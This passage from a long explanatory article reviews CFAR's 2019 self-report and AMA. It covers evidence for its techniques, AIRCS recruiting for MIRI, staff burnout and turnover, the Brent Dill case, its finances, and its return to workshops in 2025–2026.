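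CFAR seems not to have been very interested in such tests. One commenter recalled that Falk Lieder, who led an academic research group on applied rationality, had asked about working with CFAR to study its techniques. As the commenter remembered it, CFAR answered that it didn't much care about individual techniques, and that only the effect of the whole workshop might be worth measuring. This account is second-hand, and the commenter was unsure of the wording.

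Staff offered their own experience as evidence when a reader asked whether CFAR used its own methods and whether they made it outperform similar organizations. Scholl said that staff used the techniques constantly and that he strongly suspected they helped, though he wasn't sure what evidence he could show. A former staff member remembered colleagues using them informally and rarely saw anyone sit down to do an exercise as taught. An employee gave the most concrete answer, a small piece of evidence that other people can at least examine. He had started timing his trips to the swimming pool to correct a stubborn belief that they took less than an hour. Over two months of only recording the times, the average fell by about 15 minutes.

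The dispute predated the AMA. In *Open Thread July 2019*, a general discussion page on LessWrong, a reader with firsthand experience of CFAR's work replied to Achmiz's suspicion of the organization. The reader agreed that some things are hard to demonstrate and warned that people who insist on proof for outsiders will look only where it is easy to look.

Salamon later conceded part of the critics' case. In *Comment reply*, a 2022 post, she wrote that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped toward a "real art of rationality" that helps people with problems such as AI risk. She said CFAR had kept or dropped classes according to how useful the staff personally found them, and had given too little weight to whether the classes led to lasting progress on problems outside CFAR. This is close to what the cabinet critic suspected, and it undermines the appeal to trade knowledge, because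 carpenters learn their trade by seeing whether the things they build hold up.

### Why not merge with MIRI?

In CFAR's AMA, one questioner asked why CFAR should exist separately if it was good at finding researchers for MIRI. The questioner suggested that it could dissolve, join MIRI and reuse its curriculum to train new staff there. The one-sentence reply was that it was at least as important for CFAR to train people who ended up at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI and elsewhere.

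This is a reasonable statement of intent, and half of the AIRCS graduates in research positions had gone elsewhere. But MIRI still benefited most, and the two organizations worked closely together day to day. Salamon said in the AMA that most of her remaining working time went to MIRI, where she helped with hiring and with researchers who felt stuck. She was not a MIRI employee, but an outsider could easily have thought she was.

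Salamon's reasons for keeping mainline workshops are a better argument for independence than the one-line reply. A training department inside MIRI would have had little reason to try its methods on people with no interest in AI. It would also have put off people like the former participant who said in 2016 that they had come partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI.

### A workshop that was also a job interview

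Another AMA question, about whether AIRCS turned anyone off AI risk, got no reply. In January 2020 a French computer scientist who wrote on LessWrong as ArthurRainbow published a long account of attending an AIRCS workshop while hoping for an internship at MIRI. He was a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory and had applied after reading a post by Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI recruiter, that encouraged software engineers in effective altruism to apply. After he completed an online quiz and two calls, MIRI invited him to the workshop and gave him a two-day programming test. It paid him more for two hours of the test than a French PhD student earned in a day.

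By the end of the workshop, he still did not know what he would do at MIRI or why it was interested in him. MIRI's web page described the workshop as a gathering place for discussion and an introduction to some thinking tools. He had hoped to learn why the staff thought the danger from AI was so great and what a programmer could do about it. The answers he got did not persuade him. One was that AI was fewer than ten breakthroughs away from human-level ability. He also did not understand what the circling was for, and another participant asked why they were spending so much of a four-day AI workshop on it.

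He was most uncomfortable that MIRI was deciding whether to hire him. He understood circling as a request to be as honest as possible about his feelings. In other classes, staff asked participants to practice on a personal problem, and his biggest one was that he needed a job. The person helping him with it might later have a say in whether he got one. On the last day, he had to fill in a feedback form before he knew the outcome. A MIRI employee had told him to think of the workshop as a place to socialize, not as an interview. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go ahead for now.

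He also enjoyed the small groups and the technical conversations between sessions, and he thought the staff cared whether participants could cope with frightening ideas about AI. He wrote that he was glad he had gone and did not mean the post as a complaint.

Shlegeris, who had identified himself as the recruiter, confirmed the main point, that the workshop had made the difference to whether MIRI made an offer. He had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit right away, but he thought Arthur was a smart, capable programmer and that the invitation was worth the risk. He disputed the description of circling, and believed he had warned Arthur that mixing a workshop with an application would be awkward. He wrote that he was as open with applicants as he could be, and that this often wasn't enough. Arthur answered that he might have forgotten the warning,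 but would have liked to hear Shlegeris's guess before he came.

Salamon stressed that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program. Some people went on to other organizations, some came back several times over months or years, and some realized that AI safety wasn't for them. She counted all of these as good outcomes. Arthur had reported that she gave participants a rule against discussing AI safety with people who hadn't asked about it, but she said this was only her own usual practice. She sympathized with his discomfort and said that the organizers were slowly adjusting the format.

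More openness would have helped but would not have removed the conflict. Even an applicant who knows exactly where he stands has good reason to hide his worries from someone who may be assessing him. MIRI could have reduced the problem by keeping the people who led the personal exercises out of hiring decisions, but neither reply proposed this.

Arthur's account is better evidence of how the workshop felt than of what people said there. One speaker corrected him about a talk on simulating a worm's nervous system. Arthur had thought the project's failure was a good thing, while the speaker wished more neuroscientists would work on it. Arthur replied that he was starting to be alarmed by how much he had got wrong.

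Other participants' accounts were mixed. One commenter said they had left an AIRCS workshop similarly confused, but Salamon pointed out that they had attended a one-off event for machine learning researchers in 2016. AIRCS had smaller groups, of about 15, and more material on AI. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, had been to eight or ten AIRCS workshops, partly to learn how to talk about AI safety with other programmers without giving them the wrong impression. He had also worked happily with MIRI for about 16 months, so he was not a typical participant. Pace thought that most people at such events had a strongly positive experience and that the hiring question had troubled Arthur more than it would most. Still, Pace had often felt something similar at social gatherings where people's job prospects were at stake, and he didn't know what to do about it.

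The most worrying remark about participants came from Salamon. In CFAR's AMA she wrote that the MSFP summer program had produced some great research staff, but that "most of our least stable people" had come out of it too. She thought that a short workshop was often helpful, but that people who spent weeks changing how they thought had too few ordinary days to notice if something had gone wrong. A reader asked what harm she had seen, and she did not elaborate. Salamon had watched the program for years and suspected the format, though the program may simply have attracted people who were already struggling or unusually frightened of AI. CFAR planned to try repeated shorter workshops instead.

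## Burnout, money and the plans for 2020

CFAR's staff spent far more time at workshops than any summer fellow did. Scholl wrote that they were typically there for about a third of their workdays, or roughly 80 days a year. During a workshop they worked nearly all their waking hours, and semi-regularly stayed up late to fix sudden problems. Workshops and travel left them little time to get better at their jobs, and they struggled to see enough of the people they loved. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR, 5 said burnout was a substantial part of the reason.

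### Why people left

In the AMA, a reader asked why so many of the first employees had left. A CFAR staff member agreed that turnover was high. The median employee had stayed 2.2 years, compared with 4.2 years for American workers, and seven people (32%) had left within their first year.

A commenter pointed out that 4.2 years is how long people have been in their current job *so far*. If everyone stayed in a job for 40 years, a survey on any given day would find a median of 20. Doubling 4.2 suggests that people stay in a job for about eight years in total, which makes CFAR look much worse.

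The commenter was right about what the 4.2 years measures, but eight years isn't a fair comparison either, because a survey of people currently in jobs overrepresents long stays. If one person sits at a desk for twenty years while twenty people spend a year each at the next desk, a survey on any given day will find one long stay and one short one, although 20 of the 21 jobs lasted only a year. CFAR's median apparently covered everyone it had hired, including the seven who left quickly, so the comparable national figure is probably well below eight years. CFAR's turnover may well have been unusual, but these numbers don't show by how much.

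In explaining why staff left, Salamon said she had deliberately hired people with very different outlooks, which made early CFAR fertile but also an unusually difficult place to work, and that she hadn't been very easy to work with herself. Dan Keys, who had been there since 2012, said some people burned out, some felt they had learned most of what they could, and some wanted a life that didn't fit around workshops. Others got excited about different projects while CFAR stayed narrowly focused on teaching rationality.

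One reader of the report guessed that CFAR had too few operations staff, and suggested adding one to an event as an easy test. A former employee, who worked there from October 2015 to October 2018, thought this was a good guess but wrong. They had taken over the job of someone who burned out, had also left "fairly burnt", and said this had little to do with operations capacity. Another commenter argued that frequent burnout usually comes from an organization's culture, which extra people can't fix. CFAR's executive director posted a "+1" in the thread.

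Salamon's explanation in the AMA also counts against the staffing theory. She had come to think that spending too much of the year at workshops was hard on a person, and perhaps bad for them, because it left too few ordinary days. She had the same worry about the long MSFP program. She had not foreseen this in 2013. An extra operations person might have let the instructors sleep, but would not have reduced the number of weeks they spent at workshops.

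She gave a harsher account in a fundraising post for CFAR at the end of 2025. She wrote that many of the staff had worked more than 60 hours a week, and she compared their troubles to those of traveling bands. Like the bands, they did intense, personal work while exhausted and had to keep going. The staff also had psychological techniques they could use on each other, and she now thought it "iffy at best" to use these to help a colleague push themselves harder for a project one cared about oneself.

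Salamon described a similar case in *Comment reply*. She had led a participant she called "Bob" through "internal double crux", in which a person argues out an internal disagreement until every side of them can accept the answer. Bob had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After the session he was no longer very worried about the burnout, went back to the work, and burned out again about a year later. Salamon had a number of stories like this, and concluded that the technique often helped people convince themselves of things they already had a motive to believe. If staff used such methods on their own reluctance to keep going, CFAR would have lost one of its better warnings that something was wrong.

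### The Dill case

In September 2018, three posts appeared online with allegations that Brent Dill had repeatedly violated consent and caused lasting harm. CFAR provisionally banned him, saying the ban was a precaution and not a judgment. It also apologized and disbanded the Alumni Community Disputes Council, a panel of three unpaid volunteers that had already considered a complaint about him.

One of Dill's former partners had brought that complaint in January 2018. In April the panel recommended against a ban, and CFAR's leaders agreed. In a longer statement the following year, CFAR explained that the panel had left the allegations out of its report over privacy concerns. The report had "largely read like a pro-Brent press release", and CFAR said its leaders should have noticed something was wrong. By then CFAR considered the allegations credible, including that Dill had abused at least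 two partners.

CFAR also said it had been particularly unwise to let him help at the 2017 session of ESPR, the summer program for teenagers, when many of its staff already found him manipulative at times. He invited a student, who was a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man. Other staff intervened, though the student had already decided not to go. The student did not believe they had been harmed.

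CFAR blamed two underlying failures: it had put a lot of time into its curriculum but very little into vetting guests and volunteers, and it had lacked procedures that would still work when somebody was manipulating the staff. It promised to be more careful about whom it invited, and it made it easier for staff to veto an invitation or raise a concern. The changes were sensible, but CFAR described them too briefly for an outsider to judge how well they would work.

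### The accounts

Telleen-Lawton published a financial overview the day before the AMA opened. In it, CFAR (2019) reported 2018 revenue of about $2.2 million and spending of about $2.6 million. Half of the revenue came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a grant-maker, including $800,000 for the down payment on the Bodega Bay house. Buying and renovating the house took about 40% of that year's spending, and salaries took about 25%.

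CFAR received about $1.5 million in 2019 up to the start of December, 84% from grants and 16% from workshops. It had spent about $1.4 million by the start of November, or $140,000 a month. For 2020 it expected to spend $115,000 a month. This lower figure is probably the amount CFAR needed from donors after workshop fees, which were bringing in about $22,000 a month, rather than a cut in spending.

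CFAR calculated that it had about $1.4 million, enough for 12 months, but it preferred to have enough for 18. Only $650,000 of this was cash, which would last less than six months. Another $575,000 was grants it expected to receive, and MIRI owed it about $215,000 for AIRCS and MSFP. Scholl wrote, "We are not in urgently dire straits", which was fair as long as the grants arrived.

The bigger problem was that Open Philanthropy was ending its funding. It had given CFAR about $500,000 a year from 2016 to 2019, a third of CFAR's income in 2019, and was offering a final $375,000. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2020)* (2020) dates the award to February 2020. Open Philanthropy called the money an "exit grant" that would provide about a year of operating support. This is hard to reconcile with CFAR's budget, under which $375,000 would last a little over three months.

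Open Philanthropy did not publicly give a reason for leaving. It may have concluded that CFAR had not provided "adequate evidence" that its programs improved people's careers, which was the main standard it had set in an earlier grant. CFAR apparently never published the data behind its career figures, but Open Philanthropy may have seen more in private, and its survey later in 2020 was fairly favorable to CFAR. In 2022 it also recommended $700,000 for SPARC, a summer program that was legally part of CFAR but had separate management and funding.

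Whatever the reason, the loss came at a bad time. Telleen-Lawton told donors that uncertain funding was making it hard for CFAR to make long-term plans and promises, and Scholl said it was also taking staff time away from the workshops.

### What did a new researcher cost?

CFAR did not publish a cost per researcher, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. Without the house, it spent about $1.56 million in 2018. Its spending for the first ten months of 2019 works out at about $1.68 million for the full year. AIRCS took about a third of staff time, and CFAR thought it had played a causal role in nine people's jobs or internships:

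($1.56 million + $1.68 million) ÷ 3 ÷ 9 = $120,000 per outcome

The cost per *extra* person was $240,000 if the workshops raised each person's chance of entering the field by 50 percentage points, and $1.2 million if they raised it by 10 points.

The largest omission is MIRI's share. MIRI supplied some of the workshop staff, whose salaries were not in CFAR's accounts, so the full cost was higher. But MIRI also reimbursed CFAR for some AIRCS expenses, so CFAR's donors paid for less of the $120,000 than it appears. A third of staff time also may not mean a third of the money, because AIRCS paid for participants' flights and charged them nothing, while the standard price of a mainline workshop was $3,900.

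The estimate also leaves out the cost of buying the house where most of the workshops took place. But it omits some benefits too, since it doesn't count people who entered the field later or who only learned to think better about AI. It is good enough to show that these career changes were not cheap, and that a donor's verdict should depend far more on whether people would have made them without AIRCS than on the accounting.

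### What became of the plans

CFAR put its handbook online, as it had promised. It had held back partly because it worried that the techniques wouldn't work without a workshop. A former employee explained in the AMA that a reader who learned a weak version of a skill from a book might also find the real one harder to learn later. By 2019 CFAR had become less worried and wanted more public criticism. Duncan Sabien, the former curriculum director who wrote the handbook, later pointed out to prospective participants that it was free to all.

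The possible new name came much later, in September 2025, when CFAR asked people to call it "*A* Center for Applied Rationality" so that it wouldn't seem to claim to be the only one. After readers complained about the grammar, it told them to use "the" when they needed to. The change did little to address Scholl's original complaint that people thought CFAR wanted to make the whole population more rational.

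Scholl wrote in the report that CFAR was considering three-month sprints with a month's sabbatical between them. By the time of the AMA, CFAR had decided to try this, partly to give staff time to read the Sequences. CFAR does not seem to have published anything about whether the sabbaticals happened or helped. There is also no public record of the shorter workshops that were supposed to replace MSFP.

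CFAR's plans for outside scrutiny were to hire someone to help Keys with data and to form an advisory board. The board would last one year by default, though CFAR might disband it sooner if, for example, it took too much time. It would have no power over decisions, but it could review CFAR's progress and publish reports. No reports from the board can be found, nor any announcement that CFAR filled the data job. In 2025, CFAR still listed what data to collect among its unsolved puzzles.

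A lack of time or money does not fully explain this. Salamon wrote in 2025 that when people publicly criticized her plans, she used to feel that she had to change course, refute them, or prevent further criticism, for example by "withholding information about our workings". An organization run that way would have been very uncomfortable with a board that had a mandate to publish.

AIRCS ran from 2018 to 2020, according to Salamon's later account. MIRI had planned ten workshops for 2020, but there seems to be no public count of how many took place. In March, three months after the report, California told its residents to stay at home, and CFAR's method depended on putting dozens of people in a house together for several days.

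### From 2020 to 2026

The pandemic stopped the workshops but doesn't explain why CFAR took so long to resume them. Salamon attributes the delay to changing her mind in 2020 about what kinds of organization could make things better. She had come to think that too much of her work at CFAR, and of her recruiting for MIRI, consisted of getting many people to fall in line with a shared set of views. She also worried, and said she was speaking from experience, that people who got used to doing strange things with their minds because it might help with AI risk would be easy for a cult leader to exploit.

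These doubts are more fundamental than any in the 2019 report. Scholl had treated burnout, poor communication and weak measurement as problems with a good strategy. A year later, one of CFAR's founders no longer trusted the strategy. The Bodega Bay house, which Scholl had listed among the improvements, was also becoming a significant net expense because CFAR ran fewer programs there.

In October 2021, LessWrong users discussed *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a post inspired by Zoe Curzi's account of her time at Leverage, another group in the same circles. The debate shifted attention from how many researchers MIRI and CFAR had produced to what it had been like to be around them. One commenter linked to CFAR's 2019 report.

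CFAR ran workshops again in 2022. Salamon mentioned small experimental ones in which she wanted participants to focus on the outside world rather than on rearranging their own habits. That autumn CFAR held four more in the Czech Republic, free of charge, when funding was easier to get. Its 2025 announcement that it was returning "after about five years of hibernation" therefore slightly overstated the break. The longer gap came after the 2022 workshops, and CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* describes that month's workshop as the first mainline workshop since 2022.

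The return began with an experimental mini-workshop in Berkeley in June 2025, which CFAR advertised with the words "We're not dead!" The full workshops that followed cost $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income. They still lasted four and a half days and kept about two thirds of the old material, but CFAR no longer presented them as a way to help with AI risk. All of its instructors now worked very part-time. Salamon thought part-time work was healthier for them and would make CFAR easier to close if it wasn't working, because nobody's whole livelihood would depend on it.

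CFAR also advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend its workshops, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first. It said there was some evidence that such workshops, among many other things, could trigger episodes in vulnerable people.

Sabien, who had worked at CFAR for three years, publicly advised against attending the new workshops. He alleged that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first and had sometimes pursued undisclosed agendas. He thought this had not been a problem for at least 95% of participants, and he acknowledged that he had had no contact with CFAR since 2019 and couldn't confidently predict what the new workshops would be like. He declined to give details, although another commenter urged him to, arguing that only specific complaints can be answered.

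Salamon's criticism of the old workshops overlaps with Sabien's. She wrote that she had been frightened about AI all the time, and had judged participants largely by whether they might do good safety work, donate or spread the culture. She believed the November workshop had avoided this. She felt relaxed around the participants, and another instructor reported liking them for the first time "instead of feeling at war". That is encouraging, and it is also startling to learn this about the earlier workshops. But it is once again the staff's impression of their own work, and Sabien had said in advance that he would give little weight to such assurances.

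Money was still tight at the end of 2025, when CFAR had about $129,000, or four months of runway. That implies spending of around $32,000 a month, less than a third of the rate budgeted for 2020. The November workshop had lost about $28,400. CFAR hoped to raise $125,000, and preferably $200,000, and to run about four mainline workshops in 2026. It later reported falling short of its fundraising goal. It held one workshop in January, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced the next for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area.
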